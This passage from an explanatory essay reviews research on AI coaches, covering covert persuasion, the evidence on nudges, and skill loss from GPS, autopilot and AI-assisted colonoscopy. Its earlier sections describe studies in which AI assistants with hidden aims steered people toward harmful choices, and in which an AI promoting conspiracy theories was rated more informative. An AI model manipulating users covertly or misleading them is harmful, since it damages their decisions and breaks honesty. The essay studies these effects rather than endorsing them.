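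Suggested words may change the writer's mind because people infer what they think from what they have just written, or because the suggested arguments come to mind more easily afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an AI system stop searching their memories for ideas and start evaluating and elaborating on its suggestions. The woman with the earpiece would do the same, but faster and aloud. If she tells her sister "I just want this settled" because the earpiece suggested it, she may come to believe it. But the Cornell experiments measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the effects would build up or fade over months of use.

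### Advisers with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied personal decisions instead of political ones. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about money or about emotional matters such as a conflict with someone. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, which in the emotional problems were to withdraw, to vent or to blame oneself. People rated the options before and after discussing the problem with an AI assistant. Some assistants tried to help, and others secretly tried to push the person towards a harmful option.

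In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in about 42 per cent of cases after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim, compared with 13 per cent after talking to a neutral one. In the financial problems, they switched in about 60 per cent of cases after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim. The paper gives two figures for the neutral assistant, 36 and 28 per cent, but the gap is large either way. One group of assistants with a hidden aim also had a list of established psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency, but these assistants were hardly more effective than those that had only the aim.

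These are large effects on the sort of problem a personal coach would handle. However, a bad choice in an imaginary quarrel has no consequences, and someone who has no history with the other person knows less about the situation than the woman knows about hers with her sister. Sabour and colleagues also didn't test an assistant that openly argued for the harmful options, so their experiment can't show whether hiding the aim increased the assistant's influence.

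### Whether people notice, and whether it helps

Most people did not notice the assistant's influence. Jakesch and colleagues found that only 10 per cent of writers whose assistant agreed with them noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those whose assistant disagreed with them. In Sabour and colleagues' study, fewer than one in ten people working on emotional problems mentioned any sign that the assistant had a hidden motive, though nobody had asked them to look for one. For financial problems, 13 per cent mentioned one when the assistant had only a hidden aim, and 29 per cent did when it also used the psychological tactics. The tactics made people more likely to mention a hidden motive but did not make the assistant much more effective.

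Users of the basic income chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say that it was biased and was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it about as much and used it about as often during the experiment. Velez and colleagues think this reaction would discourage companies from trying covert persuasion. It might, but a company could easily overlook a drop of 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

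People can also like an assistant more when it misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the AI as more informative than those who heard the case against, and came away with more trust in AI. Thumbs-up ratings could therefore reward an AI coach for misleading its users.

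Warnings and labels did little to reduce AI's influence. The Cornell team warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, and both groups shifted as much as people who got no warning. In Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says that "nothing helped". *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read policy messages labelled as written by an AI or a human expert. Most people believed the labels, but the messages labelled as AI-written were just as persuasive as the others.

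This is a difficulty for the view that manipulation is hidden influence, because these people knew about the influence and still could not correct for it. However, a general warning that an assistant is biased is much less useful than a note beside a particular suggestion explaining which way it is biased and who benefits. The Cornell team suspects that only specific warnings like this, shown while people are writing, might work.

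### What nudges add

Researchers have tested nudges far more often than AI coaches. In 2022, Mertens and colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). At that size, the typical nudge would have a larger effect than the open conversation about basic income.

The trouble is that journals prefer studies that find something. If twenty teams test a useless nudge and only the luckiest two publish, the published average will make the nudge look effective. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with statistical models that estimate how many disappointing results are missing. Their estimates, in standard deviations, fell sharply:

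| Type of nudge | Before correction | After correction | After correction, using only the most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as a label | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as a default | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as a reminder | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Most of what a coach tells people is information or a reminder, and the corrected average effect of these is close to zero. The order of Pulse's cards, or a shopping list that Muse has already filled in, is closer to a structural nudge, for which the evidence is inconclusive. Effects also vary widely around these averages, so some nudges of every type may work well. For example, reminders clearly helped the brain-injured patients with pagers.

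Government "nudge units" provide a better guide to what happens outside journals, because they keep records of all their trials. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2024) re-examined 126 trials that two such units ran on 23 million people. On average, these nudges raised the share of people who did what the unit wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points for nudges in academic journals. The 1.4-point figure may still be somewhat too high, since Maier and colleagues found signs that the units reported their results selectively.

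*Emotion Beyond Bias*, a research review, concludes that nudges work about equally well whether or not people know about them. If the average nudge does almost nothing, disclosure may have had little effect to weaken. Even so, the finding makes it hard for a company to argue that its coach has to hide what it is doing in order to help.

These averages don't account for the possibility that a coach could tailor its nudges to each user. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the evidence on whether tailoring makes AI more persuasive as conflicting. Matz and colleagues found in 2024 that messages fitted to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, but a much larger study by Hackenburg and colleagues in 2025 found that personalisation added little.

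### Why small choices may be different

The basic income experiment does not rule out that a coach can steer its users. The chatbot could only try to influence people when they brought up money or work, whereas a coach that plans meals has an opportunity several times a day. The chatbot also had to change an opinion for long enough to show up in the survey, while the earpiece only has to influence what the woman says in the next few seconds, even if the effect is gone by evening.

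Above all, the chatbot argued against a view that most of its users already held, even if only weakly. Few people have a settled view on everyday choices such as whether to have soup or a sandwich, or whether to ring a sister before or after lunch. People give way easily when they have little to go on. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an AI's answer. When the AI's answer differed from theirs, they switched to it about a third of the time. The researchers had told them that the AI was trained for the task, which gave them some reason to trust it.

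Small effects could also add up. If a coach gave forty prompts a day and each had a 1.4 per cent chance of changing what a person did, as the nudge-unit trials might suggest, it would change about 200 choices a year. That could matter a good deal if the changes all went in the same direction, such as towards one supermarket or away from one relative.

Everyday coaching may influence people less than these results suggest. The review that found disclosure makes no difference also found that nudges work mainly when people already wanted the option, so a coach might find it hard to get people to choose things they don't want. People also find out quickly whether they enjoyed a soup the coach suggested, whereas a voter may never learn whether basic income was a good idea. And people being coached may stop listening to prompts long before they have received 14,000 of them.

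### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this with an assistant that helps people with small daily choices, such as what to eat, when to exercise and whether to ring or text a relative. For the first month, it would only record what people chose and how much they cared about each kind of choice. The researchers would divide people at random into four groups for the next six months. The first group would get neutral suggestions. The second would get suggestions that secretly favoured one option, which the researchers would pick at random for each person. The third would get the same suggestions with a note naming the favoured option. The fourth would get a single open conversation making the case for the option.

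The researchers would mainly measure what people did. Comparing the second group with the third would show what secrecy adds, and comparing the second with the fourth would show whether steady prompting changes behaviour more than open advice does. The researchers would look separately at choices people cared about and choices they didn't. They would then stop the steering and watch for two more months to see whether the new habits lasted. Finally, they would tell everyone what had happened and ask whether they would have objected, which is close to Christman's test.

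If the hidden suggestions moved people by ten points on choices they hardly cared about and by one point on the rest, the basic income result would do little to reassure users of an all-day coach. Fears of hidden steering by this kind of assistant would look exaggerated, at least over six months, if the shift were about one point on every choice.

Detecting a shift as small as 1.4 points would take about 20,000 independent choices in each group. One person's lunch choices tend to be similar, so each group would need several thousand people. Meta or OpenAI could find that many users within hours, but Velez and colleagues had to build their own assistant and email nearly five million voters to recruit 3,160.

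## How constant help can weaken a skill: evidence from GPS and autopilot

A coach that never tries to change anyone's mind could still leave its user less able to manage alone. All-day coaches are too new for researchers to have followed their users for years, but drivers have relied on satnavs for about two decades and airline pilots on autopilots for much longer. Both do work that people can also do themselves, and both sometimes fail when people need them.

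### Three routes to a weaker skill

The simplest way constant help can weaken a skill is through disuse. The woman with the earpiece has had difficult conversations all her life, but if she stops choosing her own words, she may slowly get worse at such conversations. Because she once had the skill, practice should bring much of it back.

Help can also stop people learning. Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task, and it is often harmless, as with a shopping list. But people often learn by doing that work. In a typical experiment, people who see "hot, c___" and have to supply "cold" remember the word better than people who read it. *The Generation Effect* (Bertsch, Pesta and colleagues, 2007) pooled 86 studies of this kind and found an average advantage of 0.40 standard deviations. A teenager who repeats lines from an earpiece loses no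 skill she already had, but she may learn little from the conversation.

People can come to depend on feedback even when they do the whole task themselves. Suppose the coach stays silent during the woman's quarrel with her sister and assesses her performance afterwards. If she always waits for that assessment, she may never learn to tell from her sister's face that a remark has gone wrong.

The three routes should look different once the help stops. With disuse, people who used to be good at something will have gradually got worse at it. With offloading, people will keep their old skills but know little about whatever they encountered while they had help. With dependence on feedback, people will have done very well in practice but will get worse soon after the feedback ends.

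### The guidance hypothesis

Researchers have studied dependence on feedback longest in the laboratory. Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter (1984), in *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, reviewed experiments in which people learned a movement and heard how close they had come to the target. More feedback nearly always improved people's scores during practice. Few of the experiments included a later test without feedback, but in several that did, people who had received less feedback during practice did better. They proposed what became known as the guidance hypothesis, which holds that feedback guides learners to the right movement, but that learners who get it after every attempt rely on it and don't learn to notice their own errors.

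Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, tested the idea for the US Army, which was interested because a soldier firing through smoke often cannot see whether a shot has hit. In one experiment, 72 students made 140 attempts to move a slide along a track in exactly one second. Some saw their time after every attempt, while others saw a graph of their times after every five, ten or fifteen attempts. During practice, students who got feedback every time were off target by 22 milliseconds on average, and those who got it after every fifteen attempts were off by 52. Ten minutes later, without feedback, the groups did about equally well. Two days later the order had reversed, and the students who had waited longest were the most accurate. In another experiment, however, students who got feedback on every third attempt did not do significantly better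 two days later than those who got it every time.

The best-known support for the hypothesis comes from Winstein and Schmidt's *Reduced Frequency of Knowledge of Results Enhances Motor Skill Learning* (1990). People learned to move a lever in a set pattern, and those who got feedback on half of their attempts later did better without feedback than those who got it on every attempt. The finding went into textbooks, and sports researchers still build on it. *Self-controlled and low-frequency KP feedback enhances gymnastics skill learning* (2026), for example, repeats the warning that too much feedback undermines learners' ability to correct themselves.

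The evidence looks much weaker when researchers combine the studies. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers covering 2,228 people. They found that reducing feedback had no significant effect on performance measured during practice, straight afterwards or after a delay, and that the typical study had far too few participants to detect a realistic effect. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, which pooled 37 studies, put the benefit of less feedback at 0.06 standard deviations soon after practice and 0.21 after a delay. The guidance hypothesis predicts a larger benefit after a delay, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 47 per cent of the time. Reducing feedback may well have a small benefit, but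 nobody has shown this.

The type of task may also matter. Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) found that the reversal appeared only with particular laboratory tasks and a lot of practice. They concluded only that a trainer need not comment on every attempt. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less* (2016), people learned an unfamiliar way of coordinating the joints of one arm, and those who got feedback every time remembered it better than those who got it half the time. The researchers suspected that people need plenty of feedback to learn difficult tasks, but not to learn to slide a handle. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning in a Postural Control Task* (2024) reported a result in between. Of four groups learning to balance, only the one that got feedback on 67 per cent of attempts improved.

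A quarrel about an inheritance is far more complicated than any of these tasks, so the guidance hypothesis gives little reason to worry about a coach that comments afterwards, even every time. The hypothesis is less relevant to the whispering earpiece, which supplies a line before the person has tried anything and is therefore a case of offloading rather than feedback.

### What people learn while following GPS

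Many GPS experiments test offloading fairly directly by comparing what people know about a place after following directions with what others know after finding their own way. In a 2008 experiment by Ishikawa and colleagues, some people walked six routes with a GPS device and others walked them unaided after a guide had shown them the way once. The GPS users were worse at pointing back to where they had started and at drawing the route. In a 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues, people who followed turn-by-turn directions made fewer wrong turns than people with a map or a compass, but they learned less about the layout of the place.

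*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of the 18 that gave enough data. Some were experiments, and others compared people who said they used GPS a lot with people who said they used it little.

| Outcome | Pooled correlation with GPS use | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a place's layout | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
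| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Finding the way, usually with GPS on | +0.07 | −0.28 to +0.41 |

A correlation of −0.18 is small. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 56 per cent of people who use GPS more than average would know the layout worse than average, compared with 50 per cent if there were no connection. The experiments on layout also had mixed results. GPS users learned less in two, learned more on at least one measure in two, and showed no difference in two. But in one of the experiments where GPS users learned more, people could still use the GPS during the test. Miola and colleagues judged that 16 of the 23 studies had a moderate or high risk of bias, mostly because researchers used their own tests without checking how reliable they were.

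Someone who followed a satnav to a wedding may be unable to draw the route home, but might still navigate well without it next time. To show that GPS weakens navigation skill, researchers have to test people without it somewhere new.

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) tested the spatial memory of 50 regular drivers aged 19 to 35 in Montreal. In one test, the drivers explored an on-screen maze with twelve paths leading out from the centre. Mountains, trees and pyramids were visible in the distance. The paths came up in pairs, and one of each pair led to a hidden object. Once the drivers had learned which paths to take, the researchers paired the paths differently. A driver who had learned "go left when I see the pyramids" would now go wrong, but one who had learned that the object lay a little to the right of the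 pyramids would still find it.

Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse on the first round with the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). In a second maze, they also drew poorer maps (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks (−0.26). A driver following a satnav links each instruction to a turn, like someone learning "go left at the pyramids", and never needs a mental map. Dahmani and Bohbot also cite a brain-scanning study of people travelling through a filmed city. Activity in the hippocampus, a region that supports mental maps, varied with the difficulty of the navigation when people chose their own way, but not when they followed instructions.

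About three years later, 13 of the drivers came back. Those who had used GPS more in between had declined more on the second round of the first maze (a correlation of −0.68) and in drawing maps (−0.52). This is close to a withdrawal test, and the correlations are large, but the sample is very small and included only drivers the researchers could still reach. Dahmani and Bohbot compared two measures of GPS habits with eleven scores each and found reliable links in seven of the 22 comparisons. All seven were in the direction of harm, which is unlikely to be luck alone, but the true effect could be much smaller. They warned against strong conclusions.

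In *How is GPS used?* (2024), Topete, He and colleagues surveyed 249 people about their habits and gave 61 of them a navigation test, in which they followed set routes around a campus on a screen, then pointed towards buildings they could not see and placed eight buildings on a blank map. Those who said they depended more on GPS did worse, with a correlation of −0.34. The correlation with using turn-by-turn directions was weaker (−0.23) and could be due to chance. An earlier study had suggested that GPS harms navigation by weakening the general abilities to rotate objects in the mind and imagine a scene from another viewpoint, but dependence had no clear link with either ability here. If GPS does harm people's abilities, the harm may be limited to finding their way.

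Other researchers have found no link. Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) reported this in *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation performance*. Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, asked 108 students to study a building in a three-dimensional street scene and then find it on a rotated map. Students who depended on GPS were as fast and as accurate as the others. In some comparisons they looked back and forth more often, and Yan's team concluded that dependence went with impaired spatial thinking. Eye movements seem weak evidence for that when the students' answers were just as good.

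### Whether poor navigators simply use GPS more

A survey result showing that heavy GPS users navigate worse would not, by itself, be evidence that GPS weakens the skill. People who often get lost would use GPS more even if it had no effect on anyone's navigation, so the survey result would be the same.

Dahmani and Bohbot considered whether poor navigators were using GPS to compensate. If so, they reasoned, heavy users would rate their own sense of direction as worse, and they did not (the correlation was 0.07). But these self-ratings were a poor guide to how people did in the mazes. Drivers who rated themselves highly learned the first maze faster but made more mistakes once the paths changed, and in the other maze self-ratings did not predict performance. So a driver can have a weak memory for places, use GPS because of it, and still think of herself as a good navigator.

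Retesting the same people distinguishes those whose navigation has declined from those who were already poor navigators three years ago. It doesn't rule out other causes of a decline. A driver with a new baby, for example, might be too tired to concentrate in the maze and, for the same reason, happier to follow directions than to plan a route.

Surveys about dependence have a further problem, because some of their questions also ask about ability. Dahmani and Bohbot's scale includes a statement about getting lost easily in unfamiliar places without GPS. Agreeing with it raises a person's dependence score, so a link between dependence and poor navigation is partly built into the scale. Counting hours of use avoids this problem, but few people can report their hours accurately.

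There is good reason to think that poor navigators turn to GPS. Topete and colleagues found that people who depended more on it tended to rate their own sense of direction lower (−0.56) and to feel more anxious about getting lost (0.43). They also point out that both explanations could be true, since an anxious driver might use GPS, get less practice, become more anxious and then use it more. In 2019, Ishikawa tried to separate the two explanations by accounting for people's spatial abilities and how they rated their own sense of direction. People who had used in-car navigation for longer still found their way less efficiently, but the test had only three trials, so its scores were not very reliable.

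Randomly assigning who uses GPS would avoid this problem. A 2018 experiment by Fajnerová and colleagues, which Miola and colleagues describe, comes closest. People used glasses that displayed GPS directions for about three hours a week over three months, and did no worse than a comparison group at finding their way or judging directions. That is roughly 40 hours of use, which is little compared with years of driving, and the study had a high risk of bias. Still, the results don't support the idea that a few months of help harms an adult's ability to navigate.

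On this evidence, following directions often stops people from learning the places they travel through. It may also make them worse navigators, but this is unproven, and any such effect on most adults is probably small.

### Testing people without their tools

Philosophers who think that tools can form part of a person's mind have a different objection. In one thought experiment, Otto relies on a notebook to remember where a museum is. If he couldn't say where it was without the notebook, that wouldn't show that the notebook had damaged his memory. Similarly, they argue, drivers normally have their phones with them, so a researcher who takes a driver's phone away is measuring only part of her.

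Headlines saying that GPS makes people bad at getting around overlook how well many people navigate while using it. A driver who can reach any address in the country with her phone is in one sense a better navigator than her grandfather. Miola and colleagues found eight experiments on wayfinding with GPS switched on. In six of them, GPS users did better than people with maps, compasses or verbal directions. In the other two, GPS users travelled further and stopped more often than people with paper maps, so using GPS does not always help.

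The objection doesn't invalidate the measurements. An unaided test still shows what a person can do when the battery dies or the device is wrong. Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit, who traditionally find their way by wind, snowdrifts and stars. GPS offers the most direct route between two places, which in the Arctic may cross dangerous ground. A traveller needs to be able to read the snow to check that route and know when to ignore it.

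People seem to keep doing some of the navigating themselves. Topete and colleagues found that people used GPS most for checking traffic and arrival times, which no mental map can supply, and used every feature less on familiar routes. Drivers choose when to turn on GPS, but a proactive coach offers help unprompted, so its user would have to make a deliberate effort to keep practising.

### Bainbridge's ironies

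Airlines expect pilots to take over from the autopilot at a moment's notice, which nobody expects of an ordinary driver using a satnav. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why taking over is difficult in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft.

Engineers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask the person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a well-motivated person can't watch a display closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it.

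Taking over is harder still. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how far to move a control and when, so an experienced operator may perform like a novice after years of monitoring. The operator also needs to know what is happening at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone interrupted by an alarm gets no such preparation. The machine handles ordinary problems, so it tends to hand over control when something unusual has happened and the person needs more skill than usual.

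Bainbridge also anticipated the difference between deskilling and never-skilling. The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand and still relied on those skills, but their successors would not have them. She suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that was too dangerous, giving them regular practice on a simulator. Her final irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

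### Hand-flying and keeping track

Airline pilots typically fly by hand for only a few minutes around take-off and landing. In *The Relationship Between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) used a simulator to look for effects of this on pilots' flying. They suspected that the usual measure, how far the plane strays from its intended path, would miss subtle differences between professionals, so they also analysed the rhythm of the pilots' control movements. A pilot can hold the same path with a few smooth corrections or many hurried ones. They found that pilots' very recent flying experience was related to how they worked the controls.

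Pilots who enjoy hand-flying, or are good at it, may do more of it, so reverse causation is a concern here too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) partly avoided this problem in *Flying the Needles* by comparing short-haul with long-haul crews, since it seems unlikely that many pilots join long-haul fleets because they are poor at hand-flying. They asked 126 randomly chosen airline pilots to fly an approach to landing by hand using only basic instruments. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or years since flight school. But long-haul pilots would make only a few landings a month even without an autopilot, so automation explains only part of their lack of practice.

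*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined hand-flying separately from the thinking that goes with it. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator through routine and unusual situations while the researchers varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the plane was mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental side of the job. Some lost track of where they were without the moving map, and some were unsure which navigational step came next or failed to recognise that an instrument had broken.

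This fits the other two studies better than it may seem. Casner and colleagues graded whether pilots flew acceptably, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how precisely they flew. A pilot can become less precise and still fly acceptably. Flying precisely also doesn't prevent a crash if the pilot doesn't know where the plane is.

Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on the mental tasks when they had to do without it. How closely pilots follow the flight while the autopilot is on may matter more than how many hours they use it. The study had only 16 pilots and no earlier scores for them, so it can't show that they had ever been better. Researchers have since made a before-and-after comparison with doctors who use AI in colonoscopies.

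### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Parts of the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, read like an illustration of Bainbridge's paper.

The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot and automatic throttle switched off. One co-pilot took the controls at 35,000 feet and pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed until it stalled, which means its wings no longer produced enough lift. To recover, he needed to lower the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings returned within about a minute, but the plane kept falling and hit the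 water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had switched off.

Both kinds of skill failed. The co-pilot's movements on the controls were too large for that altitude, where the thin air makes a plane handle differently. More importantly, the BEA concluded that the crew had not recognised the stall, and had probably never understood that the emergency began with a simple loss of airspeed readings. When the captain came back about a minute and a half into the emergency, he had even less information than they did.

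The crash is better evidence of never-skilling, where pilots never learn a skill, than of autopilots deskilling pilots. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable airspeed there. Ordinary flights had not taught them either, because airliners cruise on autopilot. The plane's design also contributed. When the measured speed dropped very low, the computers rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. It started again when the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, so the right action set off the alarm. A well-practised crew might also have found that hard to interpret, though other crews had met the same icing problem and flown on safely.

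### What regulators tell pilots to do

Aviation regulators have responded by asking pilots to keep practising. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent airlines a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which warned that constant use of automatic systems does not reinforce a pilot's knowledge and skill in flying by hand. It encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights when conditions were suitable, for example when the pilots' workload was low. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency gave similar advice that year.

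In a fuller 2022 circular, *Flightpath Management*, the FAA advises airlines to have policies and training for flying by hand, and treats monitoring the plane as a skill that pilots must also learn and practise. Practising monitoring matters because the Casner study suggests that hand-flying alone would exercise the skill that lasts best. A pilot who steers by hand while following the display's guidance on where to point the nose still leaves much of the thinking to the computer.

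Airlines don't have to follow this advice, but some simulator training is compulsory. Since March 2019, American airlines have had to train pilots to fly slowly by hand, fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, and recover from a full stall. This training covers much of what the Air France crew had lacked.

Aviation can do this because it has simulators, examiners and a regulator that can ground pilots. Nobody tests whether adults can still handle a family argument, and employers and app companies gain little by making sure they can.

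### Which skills fade first

Broader research on disuse supports the pattern in the cockpit. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled studies in which people learned a task and then went without practice. People lost almost nothing straight after training, but after more than a year their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. They retained physical tasks better than mental ones, and tasks that demand speed better than tasks that demand accuracy. Most of them had learned the task fairly recently for an experiment, so a pilot or a middle-aged driver with decades of experience should lose much less.

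The most important condition is probably how well someone learned the skill before the help arrived, because without the help they have only that earlier learning to fall back on. The next is how much of the task the person still does. A driver still practises navigation if she checks the traffic and then picks her own route, but not if she follows every turn the device gives her. It also matters whether mistakes are obvious. A pilot who is drifting off course can see it on a dial, but one who misunderstands what the plane is doing may feel no uncertainty.

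Judging by this evidence, the woman with the earpiece is unlikely to forget how to speak calmly or ask a question, because she has done both since childhood. She is more likely to lose track of what her sister has already conceded, whether the mood has changed, and what to raise next. The earpiece does this work for her, and nothing will alert her that she has stopped doing it herself. A fifteen-year-old who starts with the earpiece has fewer established habits to rely on, and is more like the co-pilots who had never flown by hand at 35,000 feet.

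## Evidence from clinical decision support

AI-assisted colonoscopy is the closest real-world test of whether live help weakens a skill. The software points things out while the doctor works, as a coach would, and clinics record how well the same doctors perform without it. Research teams in Poland, Japan and Norway have used such records to check whether doctors lose skill. The Polish team found a worrying decline in unassisted performance, and the other two found none.

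### How the software works

In a colonoscopy, the doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. The aim is to find and remove adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. Computer-aided detection software analyses the video live and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a category of growths that includes adenomas. The software may also make a sound. The doctor then checks the marked spot and decides whether anything is there.

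Clinics judge this work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with fewer later cases of bowel cancer. But the rate depends on the patients as well as the doctor. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 per cent of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8 per cent of younger ones.

AI detection software seems to help in colonoscopy while it is on. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the adenoma detection rate was 44.7 per cent with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. However, many of the extra adenomas are tiny, and according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial has yet shown that AI detection leads to fewer cancers or deaths.

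### One decline and two reassuring results

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI software in late 2021. The software switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so doctors did not choose when to use it. The study compared colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. It excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after installation, while doctors were getting used to the software. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before installation (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent afterwards (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

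Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed detection at a Japanese centre for three years after half of the examination rooms got the software. They matched 2,356 patients whose doctors had AI with 2,356 similar patients whose doctors did not, and tracked performance with running totals. In a simple version with a target of 25 per cent, a doctor's total rises by 0.75 after each procedure that finds an adenoma and falls by 0.25 after each one that doesn't, so it climbs over time only if the doctor's detection rate is above 25 per cent. Doctors whose rate had been at least 25 per cent before the software arrived did increasingly well in the rooms without it. The others showed no significant change.

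The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. It covered 5,013 procedures by 13 doctors, of whom seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies and six had done more. It measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

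With AI, the less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent, then fell to 36.3 per cent when the AI was removed. Almost none of that final gain over the starting rate remained once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors. The three of the seven who had found polyps least often at the start did 25 or fewer procedures in the final period, which would have raised the group's average. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed, from 28.3 per cent at the start to 26.7 with AI and 27.2 after it was removed.

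| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Four Polish centres, six months | One Japanese centre, three years | Three Norwegian clinics, about three and a half years |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No beginners | 7 less experienced, 6 experienced |
| When they worked unaided | On AI-free days | In rooms without AI | Before AI arrived and after it left |
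| Measure | At least one adenoma | At least one adenoma, tracked over time | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Change in unaided detection | 28.4% to 22.4% | No decline | Experienced: 28.3% to 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9% to 36.3% |

### Why the Polish rate may have fallen

Deskilling is only one possible reason for the Polish result. On days when the AI was on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. In trials, the software usually raises the rate. The drop could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become less careful even with the software on, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

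Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison groups had also been using it and had become worse at working without it. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI.

The mix of patients probably did change somewhat. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free appointments to see more people from their waiting lists. But the known differences between the groups don't explain the fall. The later group included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. Its median age was 59 instead of 62, but the share of patients over 60 would have had to drop by nearly 30 percentage points to lower the rate by six points. The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. However,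 they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and the reason can greatly affect how often doctors find polyps. In Norway, they found them about twice as often in people having a check-up after an earlier polyp or cancer as in people with symptoms.

Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, in one case from 39.7 per cent to about 28. Some of that is probably regression to the mean, since a centre that has had an unusually good three months will usually do worse in the next three. This could explain why the best centres fell most, but it's a poor explanation for a decline at all four. The researchers also didn't know how long doctors had spent inspecting each bowel, so some doctors may simply have hurried.

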